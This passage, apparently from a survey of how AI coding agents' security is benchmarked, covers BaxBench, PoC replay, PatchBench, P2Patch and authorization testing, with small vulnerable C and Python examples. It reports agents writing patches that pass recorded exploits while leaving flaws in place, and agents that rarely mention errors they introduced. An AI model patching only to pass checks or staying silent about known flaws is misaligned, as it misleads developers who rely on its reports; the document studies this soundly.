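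### When a successful exploit is a false alarm

According to Vero and colleagues, a successful exploit guarantees that the service is insecure. This is convincing if the attack has an effect that no secure service could produce, such as revealing a planted secret. It is less convincing if the test relies on a threshold or, as in the login example, on an error code.

Attacks that exhaust memory depend on thresholds. BaxBench's own exploits usually test whether a small request uses a disproportionate amount of memory, which would be a real weakness. The generated exploits often flood the service with requests, which raises memory use on any server.

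von Arx and colleagues also had four reviewers examine all the tests for 12 scenarios. The reviewers judged the exploits sound in 120 of 124 cases, or 96.77%. The researchers conclude that removing every unsound exploit could raise a model's score by at most 3.23 percentage points.

This does not follow. The 124 judgements concern 31 exploits, so 3.23% amounts to one exploit. One unsound exploit could make every service in its scenario count as insecure, and one scenario is 8.3% of the 12. The effect on the published scores is probably smaller, since at least one reviewer objected to every memory-exhaustion attack and the main results leave those attacks out.

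A program that turns test results into scores can also introduce mistakes. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* describes correcting a few false positives and false negatives in the security scores of a leaderboard for coding agents. After the correction, the agents still scored far lower on security than on functionality.

### Why surviving the exploits is only an upper bound

The share of working services that survive the exploits is an upper bound on the share that are secure, and can far exceed it. In an experiment described in a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), five coding agents each built the same three applications. Static tools, hacking agents and human reviewers found 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 programs. None was an exploitable case of SQL injection or cross-site scripting, two of the best-known attacks on websites, so a test suite with only those attacks would have passed all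 15.

Attacks that never finish also inflate the results. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) ran BaxBench's 28 scenarios with two newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each service in a single reply, and Claude Opus 4.7 worked as an agent in Claude Code. Some services rejected inputs that the exploits needed, so the harness could not complete every attack.

| Model, framework and prompt | Working, of 28 | Correct and secure | Attacks incomplete |
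|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, FastAPI, ordinary prompt | 26 | 17 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, FastAPI, with general security requirements | 21 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5, FastAPI, with the tested weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 7 |
| Opus 4.7, FastAPI, ordinary prompt | 23 | 16 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7, Flask, ordinary prompt | 24 | 18 | 5 |

In the first row, 23 services faced every attack and 9 of them were exploited, which leaves 14 that withstood every attack. But 17 services count as correct and secure, so at least 3 of those were counted without facing every attack. The same calculation for the third row gives at least 6 of 23. If only services that withstood the complete set of attacks counted, the score in the first row would be at most 14 of 28, or 50%, instead of 61%.

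The correct-and-secure rate can also be too low, because a functional test may reject a correct service. When Farinha gave Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements, it failed the functional tests on six tasks that it had passed with the ordinary prompt. On four of these tasks, the new service was stricter than the tests allowed. One service required passwords of at least eight characters, while a test registered a user with the password `pass1`. The correct-and-secure rate is an upper bound only if the functional tests accept every correct service.

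### What moves a newer model's score

With the ordinary prompt, the newer models in Farinha's study wrote correct and secure code for 57% to 64% of tasks, compared with 37% for the best model in early 2025. This is clear progress, but each figure comes from one attempt at 28 tasks, so the differences between the newer models mean little. Farinha also developed the requirements list that the study tested.

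The prompt affects the score considerably. On BaxBench's public leaderboard, Opus 4.5 scores 56%, rising to 69% when the prompt names the weaknesses that the exploits test for. A developer would not normally have this list, but another model can guess much of it. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model predict the likely weaknesses from the task alone, then gave them to the model that wrote the code. The average correct-and-secure rate on the function-level benchmark CWEval rose from 49.7% to 69.6%. A model with a low score may therefore be able to write the defence but not have thought of the risk.

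Exploit test results also depend on the web framework. Vero and colleagues found that o1 wrote fewer working services in less popular frameworks, and that a larger share of the working ones were exploitable. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application and attacked the results with 33 exploit tests. They concluded that the scores mostly reflected the framework. A score from one framework is therefore weak evidence about the security of the same agent's code in another.

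### Agents that copy flaws from surrounding code

BaxBench starts from an empty folder, but most agents work in repositories that already contain code, some of it insecure. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy these security flaws. They gave agents the same task several times and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

The first half of the study used web services. The researchers took 24 scenarios from AutoBaxBench and used each in four frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. In each task, the agent had to add a service to a project that already contained zero to five finished services. The new service did not depend on the others. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing service, and checked both versions with functional tests and exploits.

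GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, each three times per task. The table compares the average correct-and-secure rate with the rate in an empty project.

| Neighbouring services | Average change (percentage points) | Range across the three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | −3.4 | −4.5 to −2.1 |
| Secure | +4.4 | +1.4 to +9.0 |

These effects are modest, but they occurred even though the prompt did not mention the neighbouring services. When the prompt told the agents to follow the existing structure and style, GLM 5.3's loss doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. A warning not to copy bugs returned Opus 5's score to its empty-project level but did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. A general reminder to follow good security practice substantially raised all three agents' scores in an empty project, but insecure neighbouring services still lowered them.

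The agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to the new task. When the neighbouring services had only flaws that could not occur in the new service, the scores changed little and in no consistent direction. Exploits for flaws already known in a repository are therefore a sensible first choice for testing new code there.

The second half of the study used real C and C++ projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the XML library libxml2. The researchers removed the code around 20 known memory errors and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention the error. They also edited similar code elsewhere in each project by hand to make a secure and an insecure variant. An agent passed if the project compiled and a recorded crash input no longer triggered the original error.

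Here the effect was much larger. Across five agents, which now included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, falling from 91% to 42%. With the general security reminder, it reached 100% next to secure code but only 68% next to insecure code. The researchers suggest that the effect is stronger here because agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task.

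Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the error in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar, equally vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. But agents rarely mentioned the error without being asked. Opus 5.5 did so in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable results and Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

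## Replaying a recorded crash or exploit against changed code

Sun and colleagues tested the rewritten C and C++ code in their study with inputs that had crashed the original programs. Such a test takes little effort because somebody has already found the attack. It can check an agent's patch for a known vulnerability, or new code an agent has written where the old code was vulnerable.

### The before, after and revert test

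If a recorded attack fails against patched code, the patch may not be the reason. The attack may never have worked on this machine, or an earlier run may have deleted a file that it needs. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, therefore require three results from each PoC:

| Version of the program | Required result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
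| Original | The attack works | The PoC or the test environment is broken |
| Patched | The attack fails | The patch does not fix the flaw |
| Patch reverted | The attack works again | Something other than the patch stopped the attack |

The third run cannot by itself prevent a broken build from passing as a fix, although Wu and colleagues write that it does. If a patch stops the program from compiling, reverting the patch repairs the build and the attack works again, as it would after reverting a real fix. The tester also has to confirm that the patched program builds and passes its functional tests.

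Their system looks for flaws similar to past vulnerabilities, and an agent patches the ones it can exploit. All 23 of its patches passed the three-part test, but this is weak evidence. The researchers relied on the agent's own record of the runs and did not repeat them. Twelve of the patches were for two small practice programs. The other 11 were for OpenAI's Python library, but the paper's table of scan results lists no working PoC for it.

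### Where the recordings come from

OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused each crash. The ARVO dataset packages more than 5,000 C and C++ vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz so that others can reproduce them. Each entry has the crashing input, a harness to run it and the developers' fix.

Some of these fixes are wrong. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for the graphics library Skia in which the supposed fix only deletes a macro. This changes the size of a data type, which changes how the harness turns the fuzzer's bytes into test data. The recorded file no longer triggers the buffer overflow, but the flaw is still there. This change could also pass the revert test, because restoring the macro would make the file trigger the overflow again.

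Recorded exploits also exist for languages in which memory errors are rare. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, and provides isolated test environments for 230 of them, each with an exploit and functional tests. The best model or agent tested repaired 53 of the 230. The researchers also tried comparing patches with the developers' fixes and asking a language model to judge them, but found both methods unreliable.

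### Testing new code with an old crash

In *SECREPOBENCH*, Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2026) used ARVO to test newly written code. They selected fixes that changed a single function, removed the code around each fix, and asked models to fill the gap from a description that did not mention security. The benchmark has 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's unit tests, at least one of which must run the function. It counts as secure if the recorded input does not crash the program.

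The researchers tested 29 models without an agent framework, giving each the five most relevant functions from the repository. They also tested 15 combinations of a model and an agent framework that could explore the whole repository. The table shows the best combinations and the same models without a framework. The last column is the correct-and-secure rate divided by the share of working solutions.

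| Model and agent | Working | Correct and secure | Share of working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenHands | 76.4% | 53.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 79.6% | 51.3% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.5% | 50.3% | 68% |
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 39.3% | 73% |
| o3 alone | 47.5% | 32.4% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2% | 31.1% | 60% |

The agents did better mainly because more of their code worked. For GPT-5, a smaller share of the working solutions was secure with an agent than without one, although the agent may have solved harder tasks. These models all date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

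The most common fault in working but insecure code was a missing check. For example, the developers' version of the spelling checker Hunspell checks that an index lies within a word before using it. The agent left this check out, although it could read the code that used the index.

A recorded input is a weaker test of new code than of a patch, because new code can contain the same kind of mistake in a different form. Suppose the recorded crash for the thumbnail decoder is the picture of 32,768 × 32,768 pixels. An agent now writes a new decoder that reserves memory for one row at a time:

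```c
int32_t row_size = width * 4;
```

For the recorded picture, this gives 131,072 bytes, which is correct, so the new decoder passes. But a picture 2^30 pixels wide needs 2^32 bytes per row, and the size wraps to zero as before. Shen, Dilgren and colleagues assume that recorded inputs remain good tests of code written differently, but they did not test this, so their scores are upper bounds.

### Patches that fit one input

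A patch can also block the recorded input without removing the flaw. An agent might patch the original thumbnail decoder like this:

```c
int32_t size = width * height * 4;
if (size == 0) return NULL;          /* the patch */
```

The recorded picture has a wrapped size of zero, so the decoder now rejects it. In an ASan build, this patch passes the before, after and revert test. But a picture of 32,769 × 32,768 pixels wraps to 131,072 bytes instead of zero. The decoder accepts it and writes out of bounds once the file contains more than 32,768 pixels. A proper fix rejects every size that does not fit, before the multiplication:

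```c
if (width <= 0 || height <= 0 || width > INT32_MAX / 4 / height)
    return NULL;
```

Many benchmarks would accept the first patch. One is SEC-bench, which has 300 repair tasks from OSS-Fuzz and public vulnerability records. It gives the agent a crashing input and a sanitizer report, and tests the patch with the same input. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks when Shen, Li and colleagues ran it on SEC-bench.

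A sanitizer report includes the crash stack, which lists the functions that were active when the program crashed. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside these functions. In 64% of those tasks, Codex changed a function on the crash stack and still passed.

One example is a vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language that compiles programs to bytecode and runs them on a virtual machine. The compiler passes up to 14 function arguments separately and packs 15 or more into one array. Certain assignments need two extra places, for keyword arguments and the assigned value, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but a wrong constant made it pass 13 separately. The virtual machine then counted 15 arguments and used an ordinary value as the address of the array that should have held them.

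The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the recorded crash, which came from assigning to part of a string. But assigning to part of an array still caused an out-of-bounds read, because that code had no such check. And if the first argument was an array, it passed the new check, so the virtual machine treated its contents as the full list of arguments and computed a wrong result without any error.

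### Patches that a model may remember

The fixes for old vulnerabilities are public and may be in a model's training data, which is another drawback of using them as tests. Shen, Li and colleagues compared the agents' patches on SEC-bench with the developers' patches using their similarity score, DiffBLEU. It gives 60% of the weight to the text of the changes and 40% to the structure and data flow of the surrounding code, ignoring comments and the wording of error messages. They classed a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

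| Model | Memorised, model alone | Memorised, with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (OpenHands) | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The researchers suggest that an agent gathers more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. But an agent that understands the code better would also find the developers' solution more often without remembering it, especially if the obvious fix is a single bounds check. The score reliably identifies similar patches, with no false alarms on 100 patches that three researchers had labelled by hand, but it cannot show how the model arrived at a patch.

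### PatchBench

PatchBench, the benchmark that Shen, Li and colleagues built in response, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. All come from ARVO, and in each one the developers' fix lies outside the crash stack. The researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it to make remembered fixes less useful. They checked every developer fix by hand, removed unrelated changes and discarded tasks whose fix missed the cause.

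To obtain more test inputs, they fuzzed each vulnerable program for ten minutes with a fuzzer that follows the path of the original attack and then branches off, and for another ten with an ordinary fuzzer. The first method found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw and the second found 4. The researchers then ran all the inputs on the vulnerable program and on a version with the reference fix. They kept two groups:

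- **Crashing inputs** crash the vulnerable program but not the fixed one. A patch passes the security test if none of them causes a sanitizer error.
- **Harmless inputs** cause no error in either version. A patch passes the behaviour test if these inputs still cause no error and give the same output as in the fixed version. It must also pass every unit test that the fixed version passes.

An agent solves a task only if its patch passes both tests. The researchers evaluated 11 agents, including Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck. These were the top three systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the US government contest that Sheng and colleagues had entered.

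| Agent | Original PoC | All crashing inputs | Behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
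| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents blocked the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so replaying only the PoC would overstate their success by a factor of 1.83. It would also change their ranking, since GPT-5 in OpenHands ranks fourth at blocking the original PoC but eighth on tasks solved.

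The factor of 1.83 applies to PatchBench, a difficult selection containing only flaws whose cause lies outside the crash stack. Fewer than a third of the tasks in SEC-bench involve such flaws, so replaying the PoC is probably less misleading for a typical vulnerability.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

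Codex blocked the PoC but failed further tests in 81 cases. In 41 of these, it added a check near the crash that did not cover other inputs. Other agents' patches failed in different ways. Claude Code stopped an overflow in the 3D model library Assimp by rewriting a loop, but this changed the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup prevented an overflow in the network analysis library nDPI by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

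Comparing outputs with the fixed version caught errors that the other tests missed. Without this comparison, the share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. The researchers inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none had properly fixed the flaw.

In a manual review, 7.1% of Codex's accepted patches still left part of the bug's cause in place, even though they had passed every check. If these had counted as failures, Codex's score would have been about 55%.

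This method also needs a correct fix to compare with, which a benchmark has but a developer with a new vulnerability does not. The developer could compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but a correct patch sometimes has to change the output. In mruby, for example, the vulnerable program also handled some harmless calls wrongly.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge used a more expensive method to keep models from relying on remembered fixes. Experts wrote 63 new vulnerabilities by hand, 40 in C and 23 in Java. According to Shen, Li and colleagues, the contest used the projects' own tests to check that patches preserved the programs' behaviour, but the set-up of its final security tests has not been disclosed.

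They also cite a later study of patches written by Claude Code and by Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis. Between 16% and 38% of these patches passed every automatic check but did not correctly repair the program. This range covers only these two systems, so it is not an error rate for the whole contest.

On PatchBench, the contest systems did worse than general-purpose agents using the same model, partly because their designers built them around the limits of older models. For instance, a component of Atlantis can change only one function per patch. RoboDuck often stopped without a patch, in some cases because the model's confidence was too low. But 64% of RoboDuck's patches that blocked the PoC also passed the other tests, compared with 61% for Codex and 44% for GPT-5 in OpenHands.

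### Attacking each new patch

PatchBench's extra inputs come from fuzzing the vulnerable program, so they may miss mistakes in code that the patch adds. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) attacks the patched program instead. One agent receives a description of the flaw and writes an exploit, and another patches the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then reads the patch and looks for another way to exploit the same weakness. If it succeeds, the final patch has to block the new exploit as well as the earlier ones. This continues for up to four rounds.

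The harness runs every exploit itself and never counts an inconclusive run as a blocked attack.

The researchers tested this on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both roles. In 41 runs, the attacker found a new exploit for a patch that had already blocked the first one. With three other models, this happened in 31% to 47% of runs. The harness confirmed that each new exploit worked but not that it differed in substance from the earlier ones, so 41% is an upper limit on how often the attacker found a different attack. However, even a re-encoded old attack shows that the patch is incomplete.

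To score the final patches, the researchers wrote separate exploits that the agents never saw. The official fixes block 324 of these exploits but not the other 66, which target 40 of the vulnerabilities. The table shows the average share that the agents' patches blocked. A vulnerability without an accepted patch counts as zero.

| Repair method | Blocked, of exploits that the official fix blocks | Blocked, of exploits that the official fix misses |
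|---|---|---|
| Patch from a description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Patch until one exploit fails | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Also attack the patch for up to four rounds | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Replaying one exploit during repair made a small difference, which could be due to chance. Attacking the patch helped more, especially against exploits that the official fix had missed. The full method cost $2.09 per vulnerability on average, compared with $0.45 for a patch written from the description alone.

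Giving an agent a working exploit can make its patch worse. In the Java library Hutool, the patch written from the description blocked four of five held-out exploits. The patch written against a working exploit blocked only one, because the agent had repaired only the path that exploit used. The attacker then failed to find a new exploit against this patch, although four of the held-out ones still worked.

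Human developers also write incomplete fixes. plexus-utils, a Java library that many build tools use, had a path traversal flaw in its code for unpacking archives. A file in the archive named `../escape.txt` landed outside the target folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that the file's full path started with the path of the target folder. This blocked the reported attack, but it compared characters instead of folder names:

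```text
target folder:  /tmp/x/target
file in archive: ../target_EVIL/f
full path:      /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

The full path starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so the library accepted the file and wrote it to a neighbouring folder. Replaying `../escape.txt` could not have revealed this gap. The developers closed it more than nine years later by comparing against the folder's path with a slash at the end.

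The researchers traced 23 such gaps in official fixes. The projects later closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years, and 9 were still open in August 2026. Some of the open gaps may not be exploitable, because an attacker may be unable to control the relevant input. But these cases show that a patch can match the official fix and still be incomplete.

### What human reviewers add

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compared automatic tests with human judgement. Their agent, Kumushi, traces many variants of a crash to find the functions most likely to contain its cause. They ran Kumushi and Codex, both with GPT-5.2, on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities. Each patch had to block the original proof of concept, pass the project's tests and withstand the variants that AFL++ had found in 12 hours.

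Kumushi and Codex performed almost equally on the automatic tests, with Kumushi passing all of them on 85.4% of the vulnerabilities and Codex on 86.0%. Three reviewers then examined each of the 305 successful patches without knowing which agent had written it. By majority vote, they judged that 57 patches (19%) only suppressed the symptom.

Both agents had a patch that passed for 144 vulnerabilities. The reviewers preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the two as equal in the other 37. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, but the reviewers agreed only moderately with each other, and the study comes from Kumushi's own developers.

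Kumushi's method has limits too. In another mruby bug, the compiler lengthened an instruction after calculating a jump's target, so the jump landed in the middle of the instruction. Kumushi added a check where the virtual machine crashed. Codex wrote a small tool to display the bytecode, noticed that the target was off by one byte, and corrected the compiler.

Wang and colleagues put human review at about 16 minutes per patch, or roughly 2,700 hours for 10,000 patches. Automatic tests can reduce this work by removing bad patches first. In this study, the crash variants eliminated about one in eight of the patches that had passed the PoC and the project's tests. Producing variants takes hours of fuzzing, but a tester needs to produce them only once per vulnerability and can then run them against every candidate patch.

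The number of patches reviewers reject also depends on the agent. Iranmanesh and colleagues had two people review each patch that passed P2Patch's automatic checks, looking for problems such as lost functions or weakened security code. The reviewers rejected one patch by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 by GPT-5.6-luna.

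## Logic and authorization flaws that cause no crash

The thumbnail service gives picture 42 to a user who requests it even if it belongs to someone else, and no sanitizer reports an error. Coverage doesn't reveal the missing owner check either, because it measures only existing code. The function that returns pictures has two statements and no branches, so one request from any logged-in user covers all of it.

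A test can't detect that the reply is wrong without a statement of who may see picture 42. Testers call the difficulty of knowing whether a program's output is correct for a given input the oracle problem. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) point out in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* that a successful reply, unlike a crash, doesn't settle whether the program behaved correctly.

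OWASP, a foundation that ranks common software risks, calls this flaw broken object-level authorization. It has topped OWASP's list of API risks since 2019, and *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) classifies 84 confirmed reports of it. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a 2025 case at McHire, a chatbot platform for job applications. Two researchers logged in through a forgotten test account whose username and password were both `123456`. They found an address that accepted an applicant's number, and lowering the number gave them other applicants' chat transcripts and contact details. The flaw potentially exposed about 64 million records, although the vendor says the researchers viewed only a handful.

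### Writing down who may do what

The most direct remedy is a table of roles and permitted actions. Suppose the thumbnail service's operator wants pictures to be private unless their owners share them, and wants administrators to be able to remove illegal ones:

| Action | Visitor without login | Unrelated user | User with a share | Owner | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View a picture | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
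| Delete it | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share it | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Every cell gives one test. Nine tests check that the service refuses a request, and six check that it allows one. The six are needed because a service that refused every request would pass the other nine.

Few projects have such a table in machine-readable form. An OpenAPI description cannot express these rules. Formal languages such as XACML can, but Sahin and colleagues have never encountered a web API that uses XACML. Testers without a table often use the seemingly obvious rule that one user must not be able to read another's data.

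### The two-account test

This script applies that rule to the thumbnail service. `alice` and `bob` are sessions logged in to two new, ordinary accounts, and the script assumes that an upload returns the new picture's number:

```python
def upload(session):
    picture = struct.pack("<ii", 2, 2) + secrets.token_bytes(16)
    name = secrets.token_hex(8)
    reply = session.post(url + "/images", files={"image": (name, picture)})
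    return reply.json()["id"]

a, b = upload(alice), upload(bob)            # for example 41 and 42
alice_own = alice.get(f"{url}/images/{a}")
bob_own   = bob.get(f"{url}/images/{b}")
bob_other = bob.get(f"{url}/images/{a}")
```

The first two downloads confirm that both accounts work and that the service returns the right pictures. The last one is the attack.

| Alice and Bob request their own pictures | Bob requests Alice's picture | Verdict |
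|---|---|---|
| Two different pictures | The picture that Alice received | Bob can read Alice's picture |
| Two different pictures | Refusal (status 403 or 404) | The service blocked this request |
| Two different pictures | Anything else | Inconclusive |
| An error, or the same picture twice | Any reply | Inconclusive |

The script compares Bob's download with Alice's rather than with the file she uploaded, because the service may resize pictures. The status code alone would not be enough, since some services send error messages with status 200. The random file names keep uploads from overwriting each other.

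The flawed service sends Bob Alice's picture. An owner check stops this:

```python
image = find_image(id)
if image is None or image.owner != current_user():
    abort(404)
```

The repaired service passes the two-account test, but it also locks out administrators and anyone Alice has shared the picture with. The test doesn't detect this because it never checks that authorized users still have access.

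A test can also raise a false alarm. Bob's download would be correct if Alice had shared picture 41 with him or if he were an administrator. Sahin and colleagues give other examples, such as forum moderators who may delete other people's messages and parents who share access to a child's records. If the operator never stated whether pictures are private, a tester can't tell from the download whether there is a flaw, because a public gallery and a leaking private album would both send Bob the picture.

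A passing check also covers only one action at one address. The service might still let Bob delete Alice's picture, or might show it to him in a list of recent uploads.

### Inferring the policy from the service's behaviour

AuthProbe, Barach's tool, automates the two-account test. It searches the OpenAPI description for pairs of addresses such as `/applications`, which returns a list, and `/applications/{id}`, which returns one item. It requests the list under each account and treats the items on each list as those the account may read. It then uses each account to request the items that appear only on the other's list. AuthProbe reports a leak if the request succeeds and the reply contains the item's ID.

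Barach tested AuthProbe on a small recruitment service with a planted flaw, using two accounts with three applications each. It reported seven serious findings: six reads across accounts and one success in stepping through neighbouring numbers. It reported nothing on a repaired version. All seven findings came from the same missing check, so the count reflects the amount of test data, not the number of flaws. Barach also wrote both services, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how many flaws it would find in real services.

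The weakness of this approach is that it takes the policy from the service under test. If the list also ignored ownership and showed every application to every user, AuthProbe would treat all reads as permitted and would not attempt any across accounts. At its default settings, it would therefore pass this service but fail the one without the additional flaw.

AuthProbe's default settings would also miss the flaw in the thumbnail service, because the service doesn't list its pictures and the image files it sends don't contain the picture numbers. A user can supply the numbers and a different comparison, but AuthProbe tests only reads and doesn't account for roles.

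Another approach is to check relations between several runs, which testers call metamorphic testing. It doesn't require knowing the right reply to any single request, only that certain replies should not occur together. Sahin and colleagues added such checks to the web API fuzzer EvoMaster. After a fuzzing session, EvoMaster combines recorded requests from at least two accounts into new tests and looks for contradictions like these:

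| Replies that contradict each other | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| A user may not delete an item but may overwrite it | The code for overwriting has no permission check |
| The service refuses some logged-in users but accepts requests without a login | It checks credentials only when a request contains them |
| A forbidden item gives status 403 and a nonexistent one gives 404 | Outsiders can find out which items exist |

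The first rule can raise false alarms, since an unusual service might intend this combination. Sahin and colleagues still prefer it to the older fuzzer RESTler's rule that no user may access anything another user created. They consider that rule too strict because users such as administrators may need such access. They tried their checks on 52 APIs and found security faults in several.

These relations detect when a service applies a policy inconsistently. None of the three would flag the thumbnail service, because it never refuses a logged-in user anything.

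Login needs separate tests. AuthREST, a tool built for this, found four previously unknown vulnerabilities in four public APIs, according to *Automated Testing of Broken Authentication Vulnerabilities in Web APIs with AuthREST* (2025).

### Random sequences, reference services and planted secrets

Once the operator has written the table, property-based testing can check it in far more situations than 15 separate tests. The tester states a rule that should always hold, and a tool such as Python's Hypothesis generates random cases that might break it. The rule for viewing pictures could be:

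```python
def may_view(user, picture):
    return (user == picture.owner
            or user in picture.shared_with
            or user.is_admin)
```

The test keeps its own record of users, pictures and shares. The tool generates a random sequence of actions, sends each one to the service and updates the record. Whenever somebody requests a picture, the test compares the service's reply with `may_view`.

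Suppose the service caches each permission for ten minutes. Alice uploads a picture and shares it with Bob, Bob views it, Alice withdraws the share, and Bob can still view the picture. The 15 basic tests would miss this flaw because they check permissions in fixed situations, not after a permission changes. After finding a failure, the tool removes unnecessary steps and reports a short sequence that reproduces it.

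An existing service can take the place of a written rule. If an agent rewrites the thumbnail service in another language, a tester can send the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the replies. This finds accidental changes. But if both versions lack the owner check, their replies match and the comparison misses the flaw.

Planted secrets can reveal leaks at addresses the tester didn't think to attack. The tester puts a random string into Alice's account, for instance as a picture's title, then uses every function of the service as Bob and searches all the replies for that string. It might appear in Bob's search results or in an error message. This method doesn't detect unauthorized changes or deletions. It can also miss a leaked picture that the service has resized, because resizing replaces the original bytes.

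### Business rules, races, cryptography and rate limits

Some attacks consist entirely of permitted requests. Suppose the thumbnail service sells credits for printing pictures, and a user buys ten credits, spends them all and then cancels the purchase for a full refund. Buying, printing and cancelling are each allowed, so a table of roles and actions does not rule out this sequence. The tester needs a rule about the result, such as "nobody prints more than they have paid for". A property-based tool can then search for sequences that break it.

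A test also needs a rule about the correct result to detect races between requests, such as two simultaneous uploads that together exceed a user's storage limit. The test can give Alice nine of her ten allowed pictures, send two uploads at once and check whether she ends up with eleven. If the two requests collide in 1% of attempts, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of exposing the flaw.

Weak cryptography is harder to detect from outside. Suppose the service gives each user a login token made by hashing the user's number with SHA-256. The tokens would pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, but anyone who guesses the method can compute a token for every user. This mistake is much easier to find by reading the code than by running it.

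Sometimes a flaw can be detected only from how long a reply takes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a password check that an agent wrote for the web framework Django. When an account had no usable password, the agent's code returned immediately, whereas the secure version performs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. The difference in timing lets an attacker find out which usernames exist. A test could time many login attempts, but the results would be noisy. It could instead check that the code calls the slow hashing function, but it might then reject a secure solution that works differently.

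A missing rate limit is easy to demonstrate if somebody has specified the limit. At ten guesses per second, an attacker can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in about 17 minutes. With a limit of five guesses every 15 minutes, trying them all takes about three weeks. A test only has to send a sixth guess within 15 minutes and check that the service refuses it. But a tester can't derive the limit from the code, because someone has to choose it by weighing security against the annoyance of locking out forgetful users.

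### SusVibes

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, covers many of these flaws. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting an agent's code with little review. The benchmark has 186 feature requests from 100 real Python projects and includes 79 CWE types, among them missing permission checks, weak cryptography, races and timing leaks.

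The researchers built each task from a past security fix:

1. They took a fix for which the developers had also added tests.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature.
3. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security.

The agent under test then implements the feature. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests from the fix check whether the old flaw has returned. This avoids the oracle problem, because the developers decided what the program should do when they fixed the flaw.

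Before accepting a task, the researchers ran its functional and security tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. The researchers also reviewed every security test by hand, because some could be passed only with the developers' particular solution. They rewrote these where they could, and the number of tasks fell from 200 to 186.

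Claude 4 Sonnet, working in the agent framework SWE-agent, produced a working feature on 57.0% of the tasks but a correct and secure one on only 11.8%. These figures already include a general reminder about security. More specific advice helped only a little:

| Advice to the agent | Working | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
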